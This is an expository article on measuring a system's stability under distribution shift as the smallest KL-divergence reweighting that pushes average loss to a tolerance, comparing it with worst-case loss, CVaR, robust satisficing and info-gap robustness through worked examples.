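# Measuring how much distribution shift a model can take before it fails a stated tolerance

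## What the measurement asks

The stability of a system under distribution shift is the size of the smallest change in its data that would raise its average loss to the limit its users will accept. The system can be a prediction model, a scheduling rule or any other procedure that people test on one set of data and then use on another. Statisticians and operations researchers developed the measure because a test result holds only for data like the test data, and the data in actual use usually differ at least slightly.

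The difference between the two is a distribution shift, where a distribution is a full account of which cases occur and how often. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives everyday examples: a recommender system trained on users in the United States that then serves other countries, or an image classifier trained on photographs that must classify paintings. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022), which developed the measure for judging systems, cites a more serious example from medicine, a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted and that performed substantially worse than its vendor had claimed.

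Testers usually summarize their results as an average. For each case they record a number R, such as an error, a loss or a delay, that is higher when the outcome is worse. The mean of R in the test data estimates its average under the baseline distribution P, from which the data came. But an average of 2 can come from values that are all close to 2, or from many small values and a few enormous ones. Two systems that differ in this way look alike until the cases with high R become more common. Namkoong and colleagues trained three models on American health-survey data. The models' error rates in 2015 were between 14.87% and 15.29%, but one model became far less accurate than the others in later years.

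### Reweighting the test data

Suppose a courier firm tests a routing program on 1,000 parcels. The 800 domestic parcels arrive one day late, and the 200 foreign parcels arrive six days late, so the average delay is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 days. If the share of foreign parcels rises to 40%, the average becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 days. The firm can calculate this without running the program again, by giving each foreign parcel in the test data a weight of 2 and each domestic parcel a weight of 0.75, then taking the weighted average.

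Those two weights, 2 and 0.75, are likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the frequency of a kind of case under the new distribution, Q, divided by its frequency under the baseline. The ratio is 0.4/0.2 for the foreign parcels and 0.6/0.8 for the domestic ones. Any new mixture of the old cases corresponds to a set of nonnegative weights that average 1 over the baseline.

To compare one reweighting with another, one needs a single number for its size. The measure here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with the average taken over the new distribution. For the courier,

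KL(Q‖P) = 0.6 × ln 0.75 + 0.4 × ln 2 = −0.1726 + 0.2773 ≈ 0.105.

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Going from the 40% mixture back to the 20% one gives 0.092 nats.

Suppose someone watches parcels arrive one by one from the new mixture and wonders whether the old mixture still holds. Each parcel supplies 0.105 nats of evidence on average, so after about 44 parcels the typical odds in favour of the new mixture are 100 to 1. If the shift were 0.001 nats, it would take about 4,600 parcels to reach the same odds.

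If the new distribution contains cases that the baseline rules out, the KL divergence is infinite, because the likelihood ratio divides by zero. For example, if the courier had sent nothing abroad during the test, no reweighting of the test data could have produced a foreign parcel.

### The definition

The users of the system name a tolerance, y, the highest average cost that they will accept. The stability is then

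I_y(P) = inf { KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[R] ≥ y }.

The measurement gives how far the nearest failing distribution lies from the baseline. A distribution Q fails if the average cost under it, E_Q[R], is at least the tolerance y. "Inf" stands for infimum, which for practical purposes is the minimum, here the smallest distance among all failing distributions. The tolerance is the input and the size of the shift is the output, whereas a worst-case loss needs a size of shift in advance (a shift budget), and conditional value at risk (CVaR) needs a stated worst fraction of cases.

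With a tolerance of three days, the courier's program fails once 40% of the parcels go abroad. The divergence grows as the share rises from 20%, so the nearest failing distribution has exactly 40%, and the stability is 0.105 nats. With a tolerance of four days, the program fails at 60%, and the stability is 0.382 nats. With a tolerance of six days, it fails only if every parcel goes abroad, and the stability is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Above six days, no reweighting can reach the tolerance and the stability is infinite, which means only that no recorded parcel was more than six days late. If the tolerance is at or below the present average, the program has already failed and the stability is zero.

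Two kinds of parcel leave only one thing to vary. When costs take many values there are endlessly many ways to raise the average, and finding the cheapest is a real minimisation. For a cost with a normal distribution, the answer is a short formula, which Namkoong and colleagues give as an example:

I_y = (y − mean)² / (2 × variance).

If a delay is normally distributed with a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, and the tolerance for the mean is 14, the stability is 4²/(2 × 16) = 0.5 nats. The nearest failing distribution is also normal, with mean 14 and the same standard deviation. The reweighting that produces it shifts weight smoothly from short delays to long ones. A delay of 10 minutes gets a weight of 0.61, one of 12 minutes keeps a weight of 1, and one of 18 minutes gets 4.5. Other distributions with a mean of 14 are further from the baseline. For instance, the normal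 distribution with mean 14 and standard deviation 2 is 0.82 nats away.

Under the formula, stability depends on the margin between the mean and the tolerance, measured in standard deviations, so two systems with the same mean can differ in stability. A margin of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats, and a margin of two gives 2 nats. If a second system also has a mean delay of 10 minutes, but a standard deviation of only 2, its stability is 2 nats, compared with 0.5 for the first system. Even with a mean of 11 minutes, the second system would have a stability of 1.125 nats, more than twice that of the first. Recording the delays and the tolerance in seconds instead of minutes gives the same number of nats.

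### A guarantee and not a forecast

Every reweighting smaller than I_y keeps the average cost below y, because I_y is defined as the size of the smallest reweighting that brings the average cost to y. This holds whatever caused the shift, and whether or not anyone foresaw it.

A shift larger than I_y may do no harm, because the definition uses the most damaging direction and most shifts go some other way. If the courier stops sending parcels abroad altogether, the shift is ln(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats, more than double the stability, yet the average delay falls from two days to one. In the normal example, a fall in the mean delay from 10 minutes to 4 is a shift of 1.125 nats, and it benefits users. A stability of 0.5 nats therefore does not mean that the system will fail once the data have shifted by 0.5 nats. Namkoong and colleagues, who call the measure "no panacea", found in their own experiments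 that it was less informative about differences between systems when the actual shift did not resemble the nearest failing distribution.

The guarantee is also limited in what it protects, because it covers only the average. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small KL divergence can accompany an arbitrarily large change in rare extremes. For example, suppose a cost has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that one case in 10,000 exceeds about 9.2. If two cases in 10,000 instead come from a copy of that distribution shifted up by 19.2, the level that one case in 10,000 exceeds rises by at least 10, yet the KL divergence is at most about 0.003 nats and the mean rises only to 1.004. A stable average will be little comfort to users who fear a single disaster more than a poor average, unless they define the cost so that a disaster weighs heavily in it.

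The guarantee also depends only on the losses in the test data. Two systems with the same distribution of losses have the same stability, even if they differ internally in ways that can matter. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that a single training procedure can produce many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data (data kept back from training) but behave very differently in real use. The differences came from arbitrary training choices that did not affect test performance. Stability can distinguish two such predictors if their errors fall differently across the test cases, but reweighting those cases will not reveal a difference that appears only on inputs the test never included.

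### Where the idea came from

Namkoong and colleagues credit two earlier groups with proposing the quantity. This is not quite accurate, because both groups solved the same minimisation but reported something else.

The first came from engineering. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012) presents a way to find which inputs to a computer model of a physical system matter most to the probability of failure. One such model simulates river floods to help decide the height of a dyke. For each input, the method sets a new mean and uses KL divergence only to choose the closest distribution to the original with that mean. The index is the resulting relative change in the failure probability, so a value of 1 means that the probability doubled.

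Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) brought the method to machine learning in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interpretability*. They reweighted a test set as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, so that a chosen quantity reached a chosen mean, then computed the model's new error rate. For example, they raised the mean number of hours worked per week in 6,400 test records from a data set on adult incomes, and classification errors increased. Their theorem covers any function of the inputs, the predictions and the true outcomes. If that function is the loss and the chosen mean is the tolerance, the minimum KL divergence in their theorem is the stability. Their purpose was to explain a model's behaviour, and they did not report this minimum as a result.

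*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) does report the size of the shift. For a statistical finding, such as a positive slope in a regression, it looks for the smallest shift, measured in KL divergence, that would bring the estimate to zero. The s-value is the exponential of minus that divergence, so it runs from 0 for a finding that no reweighting can overturn to 1 for one that the slightest reweighting would overturn. When applied to the mean of the cost minus the tolerance, the s-value is the stability on another scale, and the 0.5 nats of the normal example become an s-value of 0.61. Gupta and Rothenhäusler tried it on Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets built to have practically the same regression line. The slope is 0.5 and the p-value 0.00217 in all four, but the s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0.

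In a paper first posted in December 2022 and published in *Operations Research* in 2026, Namkoong and colleagues added the use of the number to compare working systems and an account of how accurately one can estimate it from a limited sample. They also point out that probabilists have long known the same function as the rate function of large deviations theory. As m grows, the probability that the average of m independent costs reaches y by chance alone shrinks, and the rate function governs how quickly.

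This reasoning is older than the mathematics. In the 1950s several studies found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers, and the statistician R. A. Fisher objected that an unknown gene might cause both the smoking and the cancer. In *Smoking and lung cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959) didn't have to prove that no such gene existed, because they could calculate how strongly it would have to be linked to smoking to explain the difference. Zhang and Small (2026) recount in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* that the gene would have needed to be at least nine times as common among cigarette smokers as among non-smokers, which Cornfield's group thought implausible. Geneticists later found variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer, but with an odds ratio of about 1.7, far too weak to explain the association. Statisticians now call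 this kind of argument sensitivity analysis. It starts from a conclusion and works back to the smallest disturbance that could overturn it, just as stability starts from the tolerance and works back to the smallest shift that would breach it.

A large threshold can still mislead if people do not compare it with the disturbances that could occur. Zhang and Small describe a 1976 study in which Ewan Cameron and the chemist Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. To overturn the result, hidden differences between the groups would have had to account for about 100 days of extra survival, which seems large, but randomised trials later found that vitamin C had no effect. The original comparison had not accounted for the stage of the disease, and there was evidence that doctors had judged the vitamin C patients to be terminally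 ill much earlier than the others.

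## Decide whether to fix the tolerance or the size of the shift

Stability starts from a tolerance, whereas most older methods start from the size of a shift. Both use the same recorded losses, and they produce the same curve when KL divergence measures the shift. The choice therefore depends on which number people can better supply.

### Starting from a budget or a fraction

The worst-case loss is

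W(ρ) = sup { E_Q[R] : KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }.

"Sup" stands for supremum, which is in practice the maximum. The shift budget ρ limits how far the new distribution Q may lie from the baseline P, and W(ρ) is the highest average cost within that limit. A budget of zero allows only the baseline, so W(0) is the ordinary average. For the courier, W rises from two days at a budget of zero to three days at 0.105 nats and six days at 1.61 nats. Larger budgets don't raise it further.

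For a normally distributed cost, solving the earlier stability formula for y gives

W(ρ) = mean + standard deviation × √(2ρ).

The increase in the average grows with the square root of the budget, so even small budgets have a large effect. A budget of 0.02 nats adds 0.2 standard deviations to the average, and doubling that increase takes four times the budget.

To use W, somebody has to choose ρ, and few people know intuitively how large a nat is. If ρ is 0.1 nats, a group that makes up half of the cases can grow to 72% of them, and a group that makes up 1% can grow to about 8%. An engineer who has to decide whether 0.1 nats is a sensible allowance for next year has no obvious place to look up the answer.

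To calculate conditional value at risk (CVaR), you choose a fraction of cases instead. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) defines CVaR for a continuous cost as the average of all costs above a chosen quantile. The worst half of the courier's 1,000 parcels consists of the 200 foreign ones and 300 of the domestic ones, with an average delay of three days. The worst fifth consists of the foreign parcels alone, with an average delay of six days.

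CVaR is also a worst-case loss, but over a different set of shifts. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the baseline. If subpopulations can be defined by any feature of a case, including its outcome, the highest average loss among them is the CVaR for the worst fraction α. A subpopulation of that size can give a case at most 1/α times its baseline weight. With α at one half, foreign parcels can at most double their share, from 20% to 40%, which again gives three days. CVaR therefore caps the largest likelihood ratio, while a KL budget limits the average of its logarithm. The difference matters for rare groups. A budget of 0.1 nats can multiply the share of a 1% group by eight, whereas CVaR over the worst half can at most double it.

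### Turning the calculation round

Stability is the inverse of the worst-case loss. It is the smallest budget at which the worst-case loss reaches the tolerance:

I_y = inf { ρ : W(ρ) ≥ y }.

To prove the equality, first take any failing distribution and call its divergence from the baseline d. It lies within a budget of d, so W(d) is at least y, which makes d a sufficient budget. This holds for every failing distribution, so the smallest sufficient budget is no larger than I_y. Now take any sufficient budget ρ. Because W(ρ) is at least y, some distribution within that budget has an average cost of at least y. That distribution fails, and its divergence is at most ρ, so I_y is no larger than ρ. Together, the two steps show that I_y equals the smallest sufficient budget.

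The second step assumes that some distribution attains the worst average, which is always true for a finite set of recorded costs. In other cases, the budget may need an arbitrarily small increase, which doesn't change the infimum. On a graph with the budget along the bottom and the cost up the side, W is a rising curve, and reading the same curve from cost to budget gives the stability.

Neither step depends on how one measures the shift, so CVaR also has an inverse, called the buffered probability of exceedance. To find it, the user fixes a tolerance and looks for the worst fraction of cases whose average equals that tolerance. Rockafellar and Royset introduced the idea in 2010 for designing structures, and Norton and colleagues give formulas and methods for calculating it for common distributions. With a tolerance of three days, the courier's buffered probability is one half, while the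 plain probability of a delay longer than three days is only 20%. The buffered figure is higher because it counts the bad cases plus enough milder ones to bring their average down to the tolerance, so it depends on how bad the bad cases are. A low value is better, since it means that only a small group of cases averages as badly as the tolerance.

Li, Namkoong and Xia use the same inverse to certify that a prediction model has an acceptable average loss on every subpopulation larger than the calculated fraction. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) gives an investor's reason for wanting the inverse. She may need a probability attached to a loss she has already named, rather than a million-dollar limit on her average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

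The two inverses are connected because the worst fraction p of the cases, taken alone, is a distribution whose average reaches the tolerance. That distribution is ln(1/p) nats from the baseline, and the nearest failing distribution can be no further away, so stability is at most ln(1/p). For the courier, this limit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, well above the actual stability of 0.105. The limit is loose because the worst half leaves out 500 domestic parcels that are no better than the 300 it includes.

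### Two systems that change places

Suppose a firm has to choose between two systems with normally distributed delays. System A has a mean delay of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 4. System B is slower on average but steadier, with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. Their worst-case losses are

W_A(ρ) = 10 + 4√(2ρ) and W_B(ρ) = 12 + 2√(2ρ).

The curves cross where √(2ρ) = 1, at a budget of 0.5 nats and an average delay of 14 minutes. A has the lower worst-case loss at smaller budgets, and B does at larger ones.

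| What the analyst fixes | What the calculation gives | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.1 nats | Worst average delay, minutes | 11.8 | 12.9 | A |
| Budget of 2 nats | Worst average delay, minutes | 18.0 | 16.0 | B |
| Worst half of cases | CVaR, minutes | 13.2 | 13.6 | A |
| Worst tenth of cases | CVaR, minutes | 17.0 | 15.5 | B |
| Tolerance of 13 minutes | Stability, nats | 0.281 | 0.125 | A |
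| Tolerance of 20 minutes | Stability, nats | 3.125 | 8 | B |
| Tolerance of 13 minutes | Buffered probability | 53% | 70% | A |
| Tolerance of 20 minutes | Buffered probability | 1.6% | 0.008% | B |

All four methods reverse their ranking because A has the better average and B the smaller spread, so A does better when conditions are mild and B does better when they are severe. An analyst who reports that A is more robust at a tolerance of 13 minutes would have to report the opposite at 20. If the analyst fixes the tolerance instead of the budget, the ranking still depends on the value chosen, which is now in minutes rather than nats. The ranking would hold at every setting only if one system's curve lay entirely below the other's, as B's would if its mean were also 10.

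A published ranking can look steady only because it covers a limited range of tolerances. In a queueing test, Namkoong and colleagues found that rankings by CVaR and by KL worst-case loss changed with the chosen parameter, while the ranking by stability stayed the same across the tolerances they plotted. But KL worst-case loss and stability are inverses, so the stability ranking must also change at some tolerance outside the plotted range.

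### The case for fixing the tolerance

People usually know more about how much loss they can tolerate than about distances between distributions. For example, a courier's contract may set the tolerance by refunding customers once the average delay passes three days. Namkoong and colleagues argue for fixing the tolerance because analysts and engineers can choose a tolerable loss of money or accuracy from past data and knowledge of their field, whereas nobody has found a principled way to choose the size of a shift. They don't claim that stability is the best criterion for every purpose.

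The argument for fixing the tolerance is convincing in that it avoids having to choose a shift size in nats, but the result is still in nats. Someone who cannot judge whether 0.1 nats is a reasonable shift size to choose will not find it much easier to judge whether a stability of 0.281 nats is reassuring. This matters little when choosing between systems, because 0.281 is more than 0.125 regardless of the unit. It matters much more when deciding whether to use a single system at all.

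Fixing the tolerance can also make the result depend less on the assumed distribution. In portfolio selection, Norton and colleagues found that the portfolio with the lowest CVaR at a fixed fraction depends on which family of distributions the investor assumes for the returns. But the portfolio with the lowest buffered probability at a fixed loss is the same for the normal, Laplace, logistic and several other families.

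Systems A and B show why. If both delays are normal, CVaR over the worst 35% of cases is 14.2 minutes for A and 14.1 for B, so B is better. If both instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, with each system's mean and standard deviation unchanged, the figures are 13.8 and 13.9, and A is better. At a fixed tolerance, the shape doesn't affect the order as long as both systems share it, though real systems often won't. The order then depends, as with stability, on the margin in standard deviations. At 14 minutes that margin is one standard deviation for both systems. B's margin is larger at tolerances above 14 minutes, and A's is larger below.

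The complaint about abstract budgets applies less to CVaR, because a fraction of a population can have a plain meaning. Li, Namkoong and Xia write that analysts can often choose the fraction from first principles, such as by promising good performance for every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of the data. One of their examples is a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. If the aim is good performance for patients of every race aged 50 or older, the analyst can look up the smallest of those groups, which is 5% of the data, and use that as the fraction. When nobody can commit to a size, they recommend the inverse, which takes a maximum acceptable loss as the input. Hongseok Namkoong also co-wrote the work on stability, and the two positions are compatible because a fraction is a good input when it refers to people one can identify.

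Recent work in other fields uses the same inversion. Hur (2025), in *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity*, studies how far a distribution must move from a benchmark before a draw from the new one is likely to beat a draw from the old one, however the two draws depend on each other. A user who names a target probability above one half can look for the "critical KL radius" at which the guaranteed probability reaches it. (The inequality in the printed definition points the other way, which would make every very small radius qualify.)

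*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) applies the inversion to single predictions. Its classifiers learn a joint distribution of features and classes and predict the most probable class. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest change to the learned distribution that could change the predicted class. This measure needs no chosen tolerance, because a prediction either changes or doesn't. On benchmark data, predictions with higher robustness tended to be correct more often. This result is encouraging for the general idea, but it concerns errors in what a model has learned about one case, whereas stability concerns a change in the mix of cases.

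### When a budget is the better input

A budget makes sense when somebody has measured the shift. Suppose the distribution of delays has never moved by more than 0.05 nats in a year, according to past records, and the firm expects next year to be no different. The worst average delay is then 11.3 minutes for A and 12.6 for B, and the firm can plan staffing around those figures. With a tolerance of 13 minutes, the firm would learn from stability only that both systems pass, since 0.281 and 0.125 are both above 0.05. If the firm knows the new mixture of cases, not just its distance from the old one, it can reweight the test data and needs neither method.

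A budget also works when neither system meets the tolerance. If users demand an average delay of nine minutes, both systems already fail, so both have a stability of zero. The worst-case loss still distinguishes them at every budget except 0.5 nats.

Budgets are most often used in training. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model or decision with the lowest worst-case loss, whereas ordinary training chooses the one with the lowest average loss. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) fix the size of a subpopulation and train a model to do well on the worst subpopulation of that size. In tasks on lexical similarity, wine quality and recidivism, their models did well on subpopulations that had not appeared in training. A budget suits training because nobody yet knows what loss is achievable. A tolerance picked in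 advance may turn out to be impossible to meet or far too easy, while a budget always leaves a worst-case loss to minimise.

The budget also needs less interpretation in training, because the analyst can try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) points out that this kind of cross-validation can set either the size of the shift or a target cost. It cites an earlier study in which methods with a target generally did better than methods with a budget when both were tuned this way. However, if the held-out data come from the baseline, the setting that works best on them may not be the one that works best after a shift.

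Someone who only wants to evaluate a finished model avoids most of these difficulties. Li, Namkoong and Xia note that the training procedure of Duchi and colleagues solves a problem with n² variables at each step, where n is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, that is 100 million variables. An evaluation can use any model as it is, regardless of how it was trained.

### Limiting the excess instead of finding the breach

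Robust satisficing also starts from an acceptable cost, and it is easy to mistake for stability. To satisfice, in Herbert Simon's sense, is to settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Long, Sim and Zhou proposed the robust version in a paper published in *Operations Research* in 2023. As Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, set it out, the decision maker fixes a target y and looks for the decision with the smallest number k such that, for every distribution Q,

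E_Q[R] − y ≤ k × (distance of Q from the data).

The fragility, k, limits how much the average cost can exceed the target per unit of shift. Stability is the amount of shift at which the average cost starts to exceed the target.

Stability and fragility can rank A and B differently. The published model uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases must move to turn one distribution into another. If we replace it with KL divergence, the fragility of a normal cost is its variance divided by twice the margin between mean and target. At a target of 13 minutes, A has a fragility of 16/6, or 2.67 minutes per nat, and B has 4/2, or 2 minutes per nat. B is therefore less fragile, although A is more stable at the same tolerance. A can take a larger shift before its average passes 13 minutes, but afterwards its delays rise faster. The rankings differ for every target between about 12.7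 and 14 minutes. A firm that loses a contract at 13 minutes should look at stability, while one that pays a penalty for each minute over 13 has more reason to care about fragility.

On the graph of W, fragility is the slope of the straight line that starts at the target on the cost axis and just touches the curve from above. For A, the line touches at 1.125 nats, where the worst average is 16 minutes. The slope there is also the rate at which the worst average rises as the budget grows. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, prove a similar result for decisions that rest on a forecast. One planner fixes how reliably the plan should cover forecast errors, and another fixes an acceptable target. If the uncertainty affects only the objective, and certain convexity and duality conditions hold, both planners choose from the same range of decisions,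 and a formula translates one setting into the other. Here too, someone who starts from a target still has to make a choice, but on a different scale.

Even so, a mistake in setting the target may do less harm than a mistake in setting the radius. Li, Xu and Zhan tested this on a regression problem with artificial data, where the true coefficients changed from 2.0 and −1.0 in training to 1.8 and −0.9 afterwards. At their best settings, the fixed-radius method and robust satisficing had similar errors. When the setting was off by up to 15%, the mean squared error of the fixed-radius method could rise to 0.30, while that of satisficing stayed near 0.125. This is some evidence that a target is easier to set well enough, but it comes from one small problem, and a 15% error in a radius isn't obviously comparable to a 15% error in a target loss.

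*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares the fixed-radius method with satisficing when the decision maker knows something about the shift in advance. In one example, the loss is |1 − xz|, where x is a decision between 0 and 1, and z equals 1 throughout the training data. Ordinary training and the fixed-radius method with any radius below 1 both pick x = 1, which gives no loss on the training data. Satisficing with an allowance of 0.6 picks x = 0.4, which gives a training loss of 0.6. If z later moves to 4, the loss rises to 3 for x = 1 but stays at 0.6 for x = 0.4. If z stays at 1, satisficing still has a loss of 0.6, which the other two methods avoid.

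In their general results, the fixed-radius method has the better guarantee if the decision maker knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because a radius of that size is certain to include the new distribution. Satisficing can have the better guarantee if the decision maker knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, because it limits the growth of the loss at any distance. If the estimate of the size is right or too high, the theory doesn't settle which guarantee is better. These guarantees are upper limits on the loss, so a method with a worse guarantee may still do better in a particular case.

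Li, Mao and colleagues also simulated a network of warehouses that had to order stock before demand rose. Satisficing cost less than the fixed-radius method when early orders were cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and satisficing eventually cost more when the planner had overestimated the rise. In practice, the choice between fixing the tolerance and fixing the size of the shift therefore depends on which number the planner is less likely to get badly wrong.

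### The objection that such a radius is local

Before statisticians proposed stability for this purpose, Yakov Ben-Haim had built a whole approach to decisions, info-gap theory, around a similar inversion. The analyst starts from a best estimate of some uncertain quantity and draws wider and wider ranges around it. The robustness function is

ĥ(y) = the largest h such that the cost stays at or below y for every value within h of the estimate.

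The horizon of uncertainty is h. Suppose the courier estimates that 20% of parcels will go abroad. The average delay is one day plus five days times the foreign share, so with a tolerance of three days the estimate can be wrong by up to 20 percentage points. The calculation needs no probabilities for the possible shares, and Ben-Haim meant it for situations where nobody could supply them.

Moshe Sniedovich has made two objections. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that the robustness function is a simple case of the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin model, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, and that it is equivalent to an established measure called the radius of stability. His second objection, in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), is that such a radius describes only the neighbourhood of the estimate. If the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities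 is vast and the likelihoods are unknown, that neighbourhood may be the wrong place to look.

Defenders of info-gap theory reply that a maximin analysis needs a worst case, or at least a limit on how bad things can get, and that nobody knows either under severe uncertainty. Info-gap analysis needs only an outcome people would accept, and it sets no upper limit on the horizon of uncertainty.

The first objection to stability under distribution shift is correct but barely weakens the case for using it. The proof that I_y is the inverse of W shows that stability is a worst-case calculation, but the reply is right that the two versions need different inputs. The reply to the second objection is weaker. The measure is just as local with an unlimited horizon, because the calculation stops at the first breach of the tolerance. At a tolerance of 13 minutes, A gets the better score because it withstands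 shifts of up to 0.281 nats. At 2 nats, A's worst average is 18 minutes and B's is 16, but this doesn't affect the score. If actual conditions are that far from the test data, the system with the better score will have been the wrong choice.

Plotting stability over a range of tolerances helps with this, since it shows where the systems' ranking changes. Namkoong and colleagues recommend such a plot even to analysts who have an exact tolerance in mind. The plot does not help if the test data were unrepresentative, because every point on the curve measures distance from that same baseline. The baseline is still better than in the situations Sniedovich describes, because it comes from recorded cases rather than a guess. How much better depends on the records, and Namkoong and colleagues describe their approach as most effective when the baseline contains diverse observations.

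## Choose the cost, the tolerance and what may change

In the courier example, a tolerance of three days gave a definite stability because the cost was already the delay in days and only the share of foreign parcels could change. With richer data, an analyst has to choose the cost, the tolerance and what may change, and these choices depend on one another. For example, a small shift might be enough to bring a system's failure rate to 10%, or no allowed shift might do so, depending on which changes in the data count.

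### One tolerance for every system

A tolerance can be an absolute figure, such as the courier's three days, or a multiple of a baseline average. Namkoong and colleagues had no contract that set a tolerance, so they used multiples. In their queueing test, which compared rules for choosing a server's next job, they set the tolerance at about twice the lowest average cost of any rule. In their health survey, they set it at about three times the lowest error rate of any model.

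Every system in a comparison should have the same tolerance. If each tolerance is a multiple of the system's own average, a system with a worse average gets a looser tolerance. Suppose two systems have normally distributed delays with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, but one has a mean of 10 minutes and the other a mean of 12. If each tolerance is twice the system's own mean, the faster system has a stability of 3.125 nats and the slower one 4.5. With a common tolerance of 20 minutes, the faster system still has 3.125 nats, but the slower one has only 2.

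When a system replaces an existing procedure, the analyst can compare the two by subtracting the existing procedure's loss from the new system's loss on each case. The tolerance is set at zero, so the stability is the smallest shift at which the new system stops being better on average.

Economists face a similar choice when they ask whether a policy would work elsewhere. In *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, Spini (2021) measures how far the mix of recipients would have to shift to overturn a claim about a policy's average effect. The threshold for that effect is zero if the claim is that the policy helps at all. To test whether the policy is worth its price, a researcher can set the threshold at its running cost or at the effect of a rival policy. Another option is the smallest effect that would be statistically significant.

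Some tolerances are uninformative. As with the courier, the stability is zero if the tolerance is at or below the present average cost, and infinite if it is above the highest possible cost. In Spini's example, a policy's effect lies between 2 and 5 for every kind of recipient, so no change in the mix of recipients can bring the average down to 1. If the effect is the same for everyone, changing the mix does not change the average.

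Plotting stability over a range of tolerances helps only if the range includes ones that users might choose. In the health survey, Namkoong and colleagues plotted tolerances from 30% to 50%, although the models had error rates of about 15%. A user who would withdraw a model at 20% error can't read its stability from that plot.

### Costs that record only right or wrong

Many tests of prediction models record only whether each answer was right or wrong. The cost R is then 0 or 1, and its average is the error rate, p. In this case, stability ranks systems exactly as accuracy does.

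The cheapest way to raise the error rate from p to y is to give every error the weight y/p and every correct answer the weight (1 − y)/(1 − p). Weighting some errors more heavily than others would increase the divergence without adding to the error rate. The stability is therefore

I_y = y × ln(y/p) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)).

The only property of the system in this formula is its error rate, p. At a tolerance of 10%, the stability is 0.084 nats for an error rate of 2% and 0.021 nats for an error rate of 5%. The system with the lower error rate has the higher stability at any tolerance, unless both already fail.

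A different measure of distance would not help. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved the corresponding result for worst-case losses under a family of divergences that includes KL. As long as the worst-case error rate stays below 100%, it ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate. They attribute this to the reweighting being free to single out individual errors wherever they occur.

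A hypothetical example shows what gets lost. Testers sort the prompts users send to two chatbots into three categories and count the failures in each.

| Category | Share of prompts | Failure rate of model A | Failure rate of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 80% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Technical | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| Medical | 5% | 30% | 9% |
| All prompts | 100% | 3.05% | 3.05% |

At a tolerance of 10%, both models have a stability of 0.052 nats. But a hospital that adopted A would soon see far more failures than one that adopted B, because A fails on nearly a third of medical prompts. The raw cost doesn't reflect this difference, since a failure counts as 1 in every category.

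One remedy is a graded cost. If a medical failure counts as 10 and any other failure as 1, the average cost is 0.166 for A and 0.071 for B. This makes sense if medical failures are ten times as bad, but the weights reflect harm rather than shifts. A graded cost can also use the classifier's confidence. The logarithmic loss, for instance, penalises a wrong answer more when the model was sure of it. But few users could name a tolerable logarithmic loss, and Hu and colleagues warn that a classifier can be robust by such a measure without being robust in its error rate.

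Analysts can also lose information by turning a graded cost into a binary one. In the earlier delay example, 14 minutes is one standard deviation above the mean for both systems, so if the firm records only whether a delay exceeds 14 minutes, both are late 15.9% of the time. The two systems then have the same stability whatever share of late cases the firm will accept, although their stabilities in minutes differ at almost every tolerance.

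The analyst also has to decide what counts as one case. In the queueing test, a case is a whole run of the queue. Its cost is the sum of every job's squared time in the system, multiplied by 1, 3 or 6 depending on the job's type. A run is a better unit here than a single job because a surge in arrivals delays many jobs together, which reweighting single jobs could not represent.

The stability score, in nats, also depends on whether the unit is a parcel or a day. If a day consists of 100 independent parcels and the tolerance per parcel stays the same, the score for a day is 100 times the score for a parcel, because a day's deliveries give 100 times as much evidence of a shift. Scores are comparable only between systems that use the same unit.

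### Letting only some variables change

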